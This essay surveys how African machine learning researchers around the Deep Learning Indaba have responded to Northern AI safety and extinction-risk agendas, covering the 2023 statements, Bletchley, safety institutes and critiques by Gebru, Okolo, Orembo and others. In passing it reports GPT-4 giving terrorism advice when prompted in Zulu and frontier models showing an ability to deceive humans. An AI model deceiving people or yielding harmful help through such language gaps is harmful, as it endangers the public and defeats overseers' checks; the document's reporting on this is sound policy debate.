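# How African machine learning researchers have received Northern AI safety and existential-risk agendas

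## The Indaba community and the Northern AI safety agenda

The Deep Learning Indaba is an annual gathering of people who study and build machine learning systems in Africa. Researchers founded it in 2017. "Indaba" is an isiZulu word for an important community meeting. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn patterns from data, and deep learning is the form of it behind today's chatbots and image generators. Together with its national offshoots, the IndabaX events, the Indaba has become the largest machine learning research community on the continent.

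Since 2023, scientists, companies and governments, mainly in North America and Europe, have argued that advanced AI could cause mass harm or human extinction. They have funded research on these risks, created public bodies to test new models and held summits. Researchers in the Indaba community have endorsed parts of this agenda and disputed others, and many work on different problems.

### The Indaba and IndabaX

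The first Indaba took place at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg and drew 330 delegates. Co-founder Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist, recalled in the University of Pretoria's *Go Tsamaya Ke Go Bona* (2019) that Africa had previously had small regional and national machine learning groups but no strong network joining them. The founders wanted Africans to become "critical contributors" who would own and shape the coming advances in AI. Marivate said that nobody else was coming to do this work, and that the organisers had not created the Indaba so that others could define African machine learning. That attitude predates the safety agenda and helps to explain why many people in the community ask who set an agenda before they ask whether it is right.

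Attendance rose to 650 at Stellenbosch in 2018, and the event moved to Nairobi in 2019. The Deep Learning Indaba's *Urunana Impact Report* (2026) records 2,974 applicants for the 2025 meeting in Kigali, with 988 people attending in person and more than 200 others online. The organisers awarded 390 travel grants. Students were the largest group, with 138 master's students, 122 undergraduates and 98 doctoral researchers. Nigeria, Kenya and Uganda sent the most people. The 2026 Indaba met in Lagos in August, and the 2027 edition will return to South Africa for the tenth anniversary.

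Most people take part in the Indaba community through IndabaX, smaller events that local organisers run in their own countries. IndabaX began a few months after the first Indaba. Organisers propose a programme and a budget, and the Indaba contributes a grant, which averaged about $2,000 in 2025. By 2019, organisers were running these events in 27 countries. In 2025 the Indaba selected 47 countries, 44 of which held an event, and about 6,000 people attended in total. That is roughly six times the attendance at the main Indaba in Kigali, so a view common among the senior researchers who speak at the main event may not be common in the wider network.

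Research that grew out of the Indaba follows local needs. Masakhane, a network for natural language processing in African languages, started as an Indaba workshop. So did the health group SisonkeBiotik and the climate group AfriClimate AI. The 2025 meeting produced the Indaba's first full peer-reviewed proceedings, and a substantial share of the 19 papers concern African languages. In one, Hussen and colleagues examined 20 language models and found that they supported only 42 of the more than 2,000 languages spoken in Africa. A researcher who starts from that finding may think the most pressing problem with frontier models is that they do not work for most people nearby.

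The Indaba receives money from organizations on several sides of the argument over AI risk. Its 2025 supporters included Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the British foreign ministry, the Gates Foundation, and DAIR, a research institute founded by the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. Google Research (2026) announced that it and Google DeepMind were also sponsoring the Lagos meeting. Google DeepMind builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which are the systems the safety agenda is about. The Deep Learning Indaba states that no single donor provides as much as 15% of its annual budget. A list of sponsors is poor evidence of what attendees believe, and some of these sponsors disagree with one another.

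### Who counts as an African machine learning researcher

The people whose views matter here fall into three overlapping groups. The central group organises and attends the Indaba and IndabaX. It includes Marivate and Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand whom the University of Edinburgh (2025) lists as another co-founder. Its members are closest to the technical work and have published comparatively little about extinction or frontier safety. A master's student building speech recognition for Luganda, for example, has no particular reason to write about either. Not everyone in this group wants to speak for the continent. Ndlovu (2025), in *Wits professor named in Time's 100 most influential people in AI list*, quotes *Time*'s remark that Rosman is tired of being asked for the "African angle" on AI. Rosman's views on AI risk are those of a machine learning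 researcher in Africa, but they are not necessarily African views, and he might not welcome being asked whether they are.

Some researchers in the African diaspora also keep close ties to the Indaba. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist in Dublin, chaired its awards programme in 2023 and 2024. In an open letter to the community, *The future of AI in Africa, built by Africans, that benefits Africans*, Birhane (2024) warned that current AI worsens social injustice, consumes great amounts of energy and water, and depends on exploited labour. She asked "Indabaians" whether their own work serves people at the margins, or serves large technology companies and authoritarian governments while appearing beneficial. Because she was an office-holder addressing colleagues, the letter is stronger evidence about the community than an outside commentator's essay would be. It is still one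 person's challenge to the membership, though it suggests that she thought some members needed it.

African governance scholars and philosophers form the outermost circle around the Indaba. They work in law faculties, philosophy departments and policy institutes, and many have no recorded connection with the Indaba. They are trained to argue about authority, justice and the history of colonial rule, and they or members of the diaspora wrote a large part of the published African work on AI risk. That work is therefore not a reliable guide to what machine learning researchers think. The two groups are not entirely separate, however. Marivate, a founder of the Indaba, now also has a voice in governance as a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI and of the African AI Council at Smart Africa, according to the author's note in *The Deep Learning Indaba is, and always will be, its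 people* (2026).

The community argues over what "African" means in "African AI". Hellina Hailu Nigatu, an Ethiopian researcher at Trinity College Dublin, helped to run a workshop on this at the 2026 Indaba. *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape* (Nigatu, 2026) lists the possible answers: that the researchers come from Africa or live there, that they work on African languages and data, that the conference meets on the continent, or that distinctly African values guide the work. Participants named relationality, cultural expression and communalism among these values. Nigatu concludes that current practice does not always engage them, and that adding African languages to a large data collection can be mostly for show. By that standard, where a paper was written would not determine whether it counts as African AI.

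### The Northern agenda since 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed deep learning, signed it, and so did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such worries and to show how many shared them.

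Some of the signatures on the best-known public warning about extinction came from Africa. The signatories included Rosman, a co-founder of the Indaba; Tulio de Oliveira, a bioinformatician at Stellenbosch University; Jason Hickey, then head of Google's research laboratory in Accra; and Karim Beguir, the chief executive of InstaDeep, a company that later appeared among the Indaba's funders. Their signatures show that some people in African machine learning are concerned about extinction, but not how common that concern is, because people chose whether to sign and nobody polled those who did not.

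In November 2023, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda were the only African countries to do so, according to Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with 'The Bletchley Declaration'*. All three have hosted an Indaba. South Africa, where the Indaba began, did not endorse the declaration.

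The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) treats two groups of problems separately. The governments first affirmed that fairness, accountability, privacy and reducing bias all need attention. They then singled out "particular safety risks" from frontier AI, namely deliberate misuse and loss of control over systems that behave in ways people did not intend. They expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology and wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but did not use the word "extinction". The programme of work they agreed concerns frontier risk. Poorer countries appear chiefly in a passage on the digital divide and help with building capacity, which presents them more as recipients of assistance than as producers of the research.

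In a statement to Parliament, the British government announced that it had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, to give the state its own ability to test models and research their safety. Other governments created similar bodies, and Britain has since renamed its own the AI Security Institute. The countries at Bletchley also commissioned a regular review of the science, led by Bengio. The 96 experts who wrote the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), acknowledged that they still disagreed on minor and major questions about what AI can do and how dangerous it is. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated a member of its advisory panel. An African country's seat therefore goes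 to its government's nominee, and a research community such as the Indaba has no seat of its own.

Some campaigners have since gone further than the 2023 wording. PauseAI's *Don't let AI companies gamble with our future* promotes a later Statement on Superintelligence, which has more than 110,000 signatories. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

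This history runs together kinds of work that researchers usually keep apart:

- AI safety in its narrow sense is the effort to prevent severe harm from frontier models. An example is a test, before a company releases a model, of whether the model would give real help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen.
- Existential risk is the possibility of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. The usual example is an AI system that pursues aims of its own and that people can no longer correct or switch off. A pathogen that killed millions would be a catastrophe without being existential in this sense.
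- AI ethics deals with fairness, rights and accountability, mostly in systems already in use. Nigatu's research on gender bias in machine translation is a case from within the Indaba. It covers Amharic, Afan Oromo and Tigrinya, and instead of adapting English tests Nigatu and seven paid Ethiopian students built new ones in the languages themselves. According to the Indaba's awards announcement, the work won the 2026 Wangari Maathai Impact Award.

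People use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. "AI safety" can also cover social harm, so a speaker at an IndabaX who uses the phrase may mean biased loan decisions rather than pathogens.

Frontier AI has changed a great deal since Bletchley, and the opinions that African researchers published in 2023 were responses to much weaker systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

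### Three questions that "reception" mixes together

One question behind African researchers' reception of this agenda is whether the risk is real. The answer depends on how AI systems behave and what they will become able to do, not on where a researcher works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that some emerging risks are already causing documented harm, while others remain uncertain but could be severe. A researcher in Africa who doubts the more extreme scenarios is therefore taking a position in an open scientific dispute, and their location alone neither explains nor discredits that doubt.

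Whether the risk deserves priority depends on how it compares with other needs, and a researcher's location affects that comparison. Someone can think extinction possible and still believe that the next grant should go to a speech dataset or a cancer screening tool, because few others will pay for those and many will pay for work on frontier models. Anyone who signs the one-sentence 2023 statement accepts both that the risk exists and that it ranks with nuclear war. Critics far from Africa objected to the ranking at once. In the same month, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that, judging by the history of technology, the greatest risks come from the people who control it. An African researcher who makes a similar argument may be drawing on African experience, on this wider debate, or on both.

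The question people at the Indaba raise most readily is who should make decisions about frontier models. The companies that build these models choose what to release, and a small number of governments test them. Someone could refuse to leave the danger to those parties precisely because they consider it grave. The organisers gave the Lagos meeting the theme "Sovereign Intelligence", and the event page (Deep Learning Indaba, 2026) describes a world racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual work. The page proposes that Africa build, steward and understand its own systems, and does not mention slowing the race. Safety was nonetheless among the topics discussed in Lagos, according to Marivate, who welcomed the Indaba as a place where Africans define the questions that matter to the continent.

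Researchers can hold separate views on whether the risk is real, how important it is, and who should manage it. By signing, Rosman committed himself to the view that the risk is real and important, but not to a view on who should manage it. Birhane's letter to the Indaba is about priorities and power and does not mention extinction, so it alone is not evidence that Birhane thinks extinction is impossible.

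## Published arguments that extinction risk is the wrong priority

Several African and diaspora writers have argued that the risk of human extinction from AI should not be the top priority for researchers and governments. They give six main reasons, and a reader can accept some without the others. For instance, someone might agree that government testers look for the wrong dangers but doubt that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound impressive.

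Timnit Gebru, the best known of these critics, is an Ethiopian-born computer scientist who co-led an AI ethics team at Google until the company fired her in 2020. DAIR, the institute she founded, supported the Indaba in 2025. Chinasa T. Okolo founded the research organisation Technecultura and was a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Liz Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research institute, and serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. Caesar Atuire is a Ghanaian philosopher at the University of Oxford. Okolo, Orembo and Atuire write about governance and ethics, so their work is weak evidence of what people at the Indaba who train models think. Benjamin Rosman, who helped found the Indaba, took the opposite view on whether extinction risk should be a priority when he signed the 2023 extinction statement.

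Of these critics, Abeba Birhane has the closest formal tie to the Indaba, as its former awards chair, but her view of extinction risk is unclear. In her letter to the Indaba, she put injustice, energy use and exploited labour first. She and Gebru also signed a 2023 statement on AI harms and policy from FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT computer scientist who works on alignment, signed it too, so Birhane's signature does not show that she dismisses the risk.

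### Distraction from present harms

The most common objection is that the public, journalists and legislators can follow only so many AI problems at once. If predictions of catastrophe take up much of their attention, discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour get less.

Gebru and three colleagues argued that extinction risk is the wrong priority in March 2023, in reply to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. The letter's central demand was that every AI laboratory stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not (reproduced in Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models by Gebru, Emily Bender,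 Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

The four objected to the letter's use of their work. In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), they called it dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They added that exaggerated language about AI leads people to trust its output and to blame the machine for what its builders do. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* gives their priorities for regulators as transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. They still supported some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying that ignoring active harms is a privilege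 "some of us don't have".

Okolo (2025) makes a similar complaint about the whole field of AI safety. *A new writing series* introduces essays on what safety means in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Southeast Asia and Oceania. Okolo accepts that the field covers both immediate problems, such as bias, and distant ones, such as extinction, but she argues that discussion has concentrated on "speculative existential risks" and played down harms that societies already suffer. She links this to the exclusive summits at which governments discuss safety, and she wants more open forums.

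Okolo accepts that extinction risk exists but disputes that it should be the priority. Three months later, she co-wrote *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025), a policy brief warning that advanced AI could cause large-scale devastation, "or even human extinction", long before its promised benefits arrive.

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) suggest in *AI and the falling sky* that existential risk from AI may crowd out other concerns because it makes headlines, which leads people to amplify it and give it more weight than the evidence supports. In a short companion article, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, they write more bluntly that catastrophe "sells too well" and that a biased algorithm looks trifling next to annihilation. They still want ethicists to take the risk seriously, alongside other concerns that include existential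 risks unrelated to AI, such as drug-resistant infections.

Gebru has described meeting this attitude herself. In Truthdig's transcript of a 2023 event, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she recalled that a CNN interviewer had asked Geoffrey Hinton about her worries over language models. She said Hinton called them minuscule compared with his own.

The most careful reply comes from a group of philosophers based mostly in Belgium. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restated the objection as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

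- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives who favour self-regulation come to dominate policy debate.
- Companies turn public discussion towards the future.
- Politicians write laws for systems that do not yet exist.

The second premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract people from present harms.

The philosophers agree that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the increase. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. They add that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the group is not neutral.

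Others have argued that there is no need to choose between addressing extreme risks and present harms. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, held that accepting that AI poses extreme risks is no reason to stop talking about present harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how the public assesses risk, recommends addressing the two together because good regulation has to deal with both.

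Neither side has shown what would have happened without warnings about extinction. The governments at Bletchley agreed a programme of work on frontier risk, as the critics would expect. But without fear of frontier models, Britain might have held no summit, rather than a summit on bias. The effect on individual readers is easier to establish, because experimenters can show people a warning and then ask what worries them.

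### Scarce money and talent

The opportunity-cost argument holds that work on extinction uses scarce money, computing power and trained people that would do more good on other problems. It applies even if the public can worry about both at once, because a funder can spend a grant only once.

Singh and Vale noted in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute, that institutions in the North set most of the research agenda. Those institutions therefore decide which problems receive the limited money available. The two were doctoral candidates in Edinburgh and Leiden, and the essay dates from about 2021, before ChatGPT.

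Jecker and colleagues tie the problem to effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. They quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asked why anyone would buy malaria nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". They report that William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that the view favours moving resources away from the world's poor and towards preventing extinction. At the Truthdig event, Gebru complained that people with these beliefs, once on the fringe of AI, were now at the forefront of its funding and were preventing her from doing her job.

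The argument is especially strong in Africa because resources are so scarce. African researchers contribute less than 0.05% of the publications at AI conferences, according to Okolo. In Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), Grace Chege, a researcher at the ILINA Program, which trains Africans in AI safety, listed further shortages, including computing power, electricity, internet access and money for safety work. The average IndabaX grant is about $2,000, so one foreign fellowship could change what a strong student chooses to study.

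In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, disputes the claim that extinction research has used up the money for other causes. Brennan notes that large funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between people alive now and future generations. Brennan compares them to apple pickers who take the easy fruit from many trees instead of stripping the fullest one, because as the cheap ways to reduce one danger run out, the next dollar does more good elsewhere. Brennan adds that measures that help people now, such as better health and education, usually also better prepare humanity for later dangers.

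Some advocates of AI safety argue instead that the two kinds of work overlap. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, argue that spending on safety supports long-term development in emerging economies instead of obstructing it. For example, according to the policy brief on Africa that Okolo co-wrote, OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when users wrote to it in Zulu. Closing that gap would require Zulu speakers and Zulu text, which a team building ordinary language tools also needs.

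The argument that extinction-risk work takes resources from more urgent research is more convincing about researchers' time than about donors' money. A donor who funds alignment research out of fear of extinction would probably not give the same sum to a Luganda speech dataset, so ending the grant would do little for speech recognition. But a doctoral student in Kampala who spends four years testing frontier models cannot spend those years on crop disease.

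### Whose survival counts

Singh and Vale also questioned the usual definition of existential risk, which considers only the fate of humanity as a whole. They argued that whether people survive a hazard depends on their exposure and vulnerability as well as its force. Societies with weak safety nets and a colonial past are more vulnerable, so a shock that a rich country could absorb might threaten the survival of a population in a poor one.

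Singh and Vale gave military, economic and environmental examples:

- A United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used weapons able to find targets after launch without further human control.
- Chatbots threatened call-centre jobs in countries such as the Philippines, where many people had no other source of income.
- Mining for AI hardware and the dumping of electronic waste did most of their damage in the South.

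They judged these dangers to be as large and as morally important as those in the literature on superintelligence, and thought the dangers deserved more concern. They did not try to prove that superintelligence is impossible, but thought people find such a risk "sexy" because it is sudden, technological and easy to picture.

Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, made a related claim five years later with more everyday cases, citing credit-scoring systems that shut informal workers out of finance and automated welfare systems that offer no means of appeal. She calls such harms existential because of their "slow violence". She also says that fears about frontier models are legitimate and deserve serious attention.

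A second version of the argument is about people who do not exist yet. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, explained the reasoning at the Truthdig event. About 1.3 billion people live in multidimensional poverty today, while one estimate puts the number who could live in the reachable universe at 10^58. If one multiplies probabilities by lives, reducing the chance of extinction by only one part in 10^48 would save ten billion expected lives, which is more than the world's population and would outweigh any programme against poverty.

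Jecker and colleagues object to the comparison itself. MacAskill presents longtermism as the standpoint of all humanity, but its main advocates come from the technology industry and from a movement whose typical member is a young, white, university-educated man in the North. Many moral traditions outside the West start from a person's ties to family and community rather than from total welfare. Jecker and colleagues also argue that people who never come into existence are not wronged by it.

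That is a serious objection to longtermism, but the case for preventing extinction does not depend on longtermism. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, including everyone in Africa, and people can object to that without having any view about the distant future. As Brennan points out, the underlying disagreement is mostly factual. Someone who thinks AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

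The wider definition also has drawbacks. Swoboda and colleagues complain that people on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and they propose keeping "existential" for extinction. A call centre closure can ruin hundreds of families without endangering a population's survival, and using the same word for both kinds of harm makes it harder to decide what to do about either.

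Singh and Vale's premise about vulnerability can also support the opposite conclusion. If weak institutions make ordinary shocks worse, they would also make an engineered pandemic worse. Wiaterek and colleagues reason this way in their brief. They expect the effects of advanced AI to be more severe in Africa than elsewhere, and conclude that Africa needs its own experts on severe risk.

### Who gains from talk of extinction

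The chief executives who signed the extinction statement were building the systems it warned about. Critics infer that the warning serves the executives' companies by suggesting that their products are immensely powerful and by making their leaders the natural people for governments to consult. In their view, it also draws attention away from the companies' decisions by presenting the machine as the danger.

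Gebru and Torres developed this suspicion into a theory about the origins of the whole enterprise. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements and schools of thought:

- Transhumanism: the use of technology to enhance human bodies and minds radically.
- Extropianism: the first organised transhumanist movement, which grew up around 1990.
- Singularitarianism: the expectation that an AI will improve itself until it far surpasses people.
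- Cosmism: in its modern form, a plan to colonise space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism: a community that tries to improve human reasoning.
- Effective altruism: the attempt to do the most good by evidence and argument.
- Longtermism: the view that effects on the far future matter most, or very greatly.

Gebru and Torres argue that the movements they call TESCREAL share members, donors and a vision of the future, and descend from twentieth-century eugenics by way of transhumanism. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their evidence, which includes writings by leading figures, investigative reporting and histories of eugenics. Gebru and Torres also argue that the hope of an AI utopia and the fear of an AI apocalypse are closely related, because both make the builders of AGI into the guardians of humanity. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* accuses the movement to build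 AGI of using the language of "safety" to "evade accountability".

Gebru's main example is a group of workers in Kenya. She told the Truthdig audience that they had been filtering disturbing text for ChatGPT while OpenAI was announcing a team to align superintelligent AI. One of them said that five months of the work had left him in a mental state that led to the loss of his family. She also recalled that OpenAI had asked the US Congress for regulation, then warned that it might leave the European Union when the EU began to regulate. Gebru also signed an open letter about press coverage of AI. According to Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, its signatories objected that technology executives and their public relations departments had defined coverage of the dangers.

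Jecker and colleagues make the milder claim that the companies have a conflict of interest. They cite figures showing that industry-affiliated authors published 71% more on AI ethics than academics between 2014 and 2022. A 2019 review of 84 sets of ethics guidelines found none from African or South American countries. These numbers support the charge that industry has too much influence over AI ethics, but not that industry invented the fear of extinction, since most of the documents are about subjects other than extinction.

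The warning could be true even if some people had a motive for issuing it, and many who issued it had no such motive. Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the extinction statement alongside the executives. Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company.

Brennan accepts that TESCREAL describes a set of assumptions common in Silicon Valley, but objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. The label covers both Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop indefinitely, and Marc Andreessen, an investor who thinks delay will cause deaths, so it cannot be used to explain why only Yudkowsky fears extinction.

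The two inventors of the term disagree about the risk. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has written that advanced technology will almost certainly bring a global catastrophe if development continues at its present rate. Gebru comes closer than any other critic discussed so far to denying the risk. She told the same audience not to believe the "superintelligence hype" and said that the ways the technology could harm people were not really new.

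Critics can no longer treat the abilities of AI systems as mainly a product of marketing, though companies still have reasons to exaggerate. In 2023 Gebru could point to a text detector that OpenAI had promoted and then quietly withdrawn, and to chatbots whose answers people trusted too readily. The general-purpose models of late 2026 prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and carry out software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Orembo reports that scientists at a United Nations meeting on AI governance in July 2026 warned that frontier models had shown the ability to deceive humans.

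High ability in AI systems does not by itself show that extinction is likely, because the risk also depends on what the systems tend to do and how well people control them. Gebru's claims about labour and accountability still apply despite the change in the technology, because a company can underpay data workers whether its model is good or bad.

### Testing a system with no defined task

Gebru also raises an engineering objection that does not depend on anyone's motives. Engineers test a product against its intended job, under the conditions in which it will be used. A team that builds speech recognition for Luganda-speaking nurses can record nurses in clinics, count the system's errors and decide how many are too many. A general-purpose model has no specific job to test against, because its makers offer it for almost any task, in any language users try.

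Gebru and Torres conclude that AGI is unsafe by design. In Jaiswal's summary, they argue that nobody can devise suitable tests of what such a system should and should not do. The huge training datasets make this harder because developers are less likely to document or understand them. Gebru and Torres propose that developers stop trying to build AGI and work on defined tasks for which engineers can write safety protocols. Gebru made a similar argument before ChatGPT was released. In Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru* (2022), an account of a lecture at Stanford's Center for African Studies, she opposes the "push for generality" in machine learning and wants researchers to work "context by context, community by community".

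Engineers with no interest in TESCREAL have described the same difficulty. Trail of Bits, an American security company, told the US government that generative models lack a defined "operational envelope", a stated range of conditions in which they are supposed to work. They have so many possible applications that evaluating their risk and safety becomes intractable. The company recommended that assessors check specific claims about a system instead of auditing its general properties.

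This argument should appeal to many people at the Indaba, whose research groups mostly work on defined problems in language, health and climate. It also puts Gebru closer to the safety campaigners than either side usually admits. If general-purpose models are untestable and therefore unsafe, companies should not be releasing more powerful ones. The pause letter recommended much the same thing, though because of a different fear. Gebru is disputing here that companies can make these systems safe by aligning them, not that the systems are dangerous.

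Safety researchers answer that a test can be useful without covering every use. Without knowing everything a model will be used for, a tester can still check whether it gives real help to someone making a pathogen. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, lists separate work on dangerous capabilities, on what systems tend to do and on loss of control. It also includes research on defining a system's purpose, so the field recognises the problem that Gebru raises, although it has not solved it. Tests can reveal particular dangers, but they cannot certify that a model with unlimited uses is safe.

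The proposal to build only narrow systems also comes too late for the general-purpose models that companies have already released. More than a billion people use AI, and refusing to test these models because the tests are incomplete would leave those people less protected. Gebru's argument is stronger as advice to African researchers on what to build than as advice on what to do with systems that other people have built.

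### What safety institutes measure

Orembo makes a different criticism of the tests, which is that countries have not yet agreed on what safety is. This was a reply to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. He told governments at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, that when countries align on how they test AI and assign responsibility, safety travels with the technology.

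Orembo divides AI risks into two kinds. Model risks come from what a system is capable of, such as deceiving people, acting on its own, attacking computer networks or helping to make biological weapons. Deployment risks come from what happens after the system is released, such as discrimination, surveillance, failures in poorly supported languages and decisions that the people affected cannot challenge. AI safety institutes concentrate on model risks. A model can therefore pass every frontier safety evaluation and still do harm in a new country, because the institutions and people around it are different.

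Part of the reason, Orembo argues, is that AI safety proposals assume institutions that some countries lack. A transparency report protects people in a country with working courts, a data protection authority with real powers and journalists who will read it, but may change nothing without them. She also cites a preliminary report from the UN's scientific panel on AI, on which Marivate sits, describing systems that had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Such an error can kill a patient, but frontier safety evaluations rarely catch it because they seldom include the languages concerned.

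Okolo had earlier criticized capability tests on similar grounds. Popular benchmarks rely heavily on American knowledge, and developers have used the US bar exam to show what their models can do. Okolo suggests adding exams such as the West African Senior School Certificate. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) connect the neglect to the power of Western governments and companies, which dominate the frameworks for governing AI and often sideline other countries' priorities.

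Defenders of the institutes can point out that safety researchers do not ignore deployment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes research on downstream impacts and on the safety of whole systems. However, listing a topic in a research agenda does not produce a working test or ensure that the testing team includes a Hausa speaker.

A better defence is that the two jobs need different people. Testing before release whether a model would help with a biological weapon requires access that companies grant to very few outsiders, while testing whether a welfare system treats claimants in Nairobi fairly requires knowledge of Kenyan law, languages and government offices. A safety institute in London is well placed for the first job but not the second. On this view, the institutes are right to test model risks, and the failure is that few bodies have the money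 or authority to do the rest.

The division between model and deployment risks is also less clear than Orembo suggests. When GPT-4 gave advice on terrorism in Zulu, the danger was as severe as those the institutes look for, but it came from a language failure, which Orembo counts as a deployment risk. Chege's definition of AI safety at the Brookings event covers such cases: preventing harm to society from frontier systems, including present risks that could grow as the systems do. The overlap supports Orembo's practical case, because a test that leaves out African languages can miss severe risks as well as everyday ones.

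Orembo proposes a regional safety institute, working through the African Union, that would pool scarce experts and produce evidence from African settings. She does not ask for an end to frontier testing. Kenya has joined the international network of safety institutes and set up a regulatory sandbox, in which officials supervise new AI applications. She thinks such efforts still need the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier models.

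## Published criticism of Northern AI ethics

African researchers who doubt that extinction risk should come first do not always side with AI ethics as North American and European institutions practise it. Shakir Mohamed, a co-founder of the Indaba who was then working at DeepMind in London, criticised both fields in *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020). He, Png and Isaac objected that the Asilomar principles, an early set of guidelines from a 2017 meeting in California, concentrated on autonomous weapons and the safety of AGI. They called both issues critical, but said the guidelines ignored the people in conflict zones who would feel the dangers first. They also warned that wealthy countries dominate the debate on AI ethics, at the expense of local knowledge.

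### Whose harms the field discusses

Abeba Birhane, the Indaba's former awards chair, has measured how AI ethics researchers write about harm. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Birhane, Ruane and colleagues scored 526 papers from the 2018 to 2021 meetings of FAccT and AIES, the field's two leading conferences, using their abstracts, introductions and conclusions. Two people independently scored 91% of the papers and seldom disagreed.

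Forty percent of the papers did not mention any effect of AI on people, and another 31% mentioned unequal harm only in passing. When authors did name the people harmed, they most often identified them by race or gender. A common example was COMPAS, software that predicts whether an American defendant will reoffend. Many authors tried to make its scores fairer, but Birhane and colleagues complain that few asked why society treats some people as more likely to be criminals.

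The field improved during those four years. The share of papers that mentioned no effect on people fell from 61% to 29%, and the share that dealt substantially with unequal harm rose from 12% to 37%. The count stops before ChatGPT's release, and the team did not score papers by country, so the count is only indirect evidence that the field neglects Africans.

Birhane and colleagues also give "threats from super-intelligence" as an example of a hypothetical question that can distract ethicists from people AI already harms. This criticism is about priorities and leaves open whether the threat is real.

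### Fairness categories from another society

Engineers usually check a model's fairness by comparing its results across groups. One common test, demographic parity, requires the model to select the same share of every group. Another, equality of opportunity, requires it to select the same share of the qualified people in every group. According to *Globalizing Fairness Attributes in Machine Learning* (Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues, 2023), researchers developed these measures with American anti-discrimination law in mind. The measures work with any set of groups, so someone has to choose which ones to compare.

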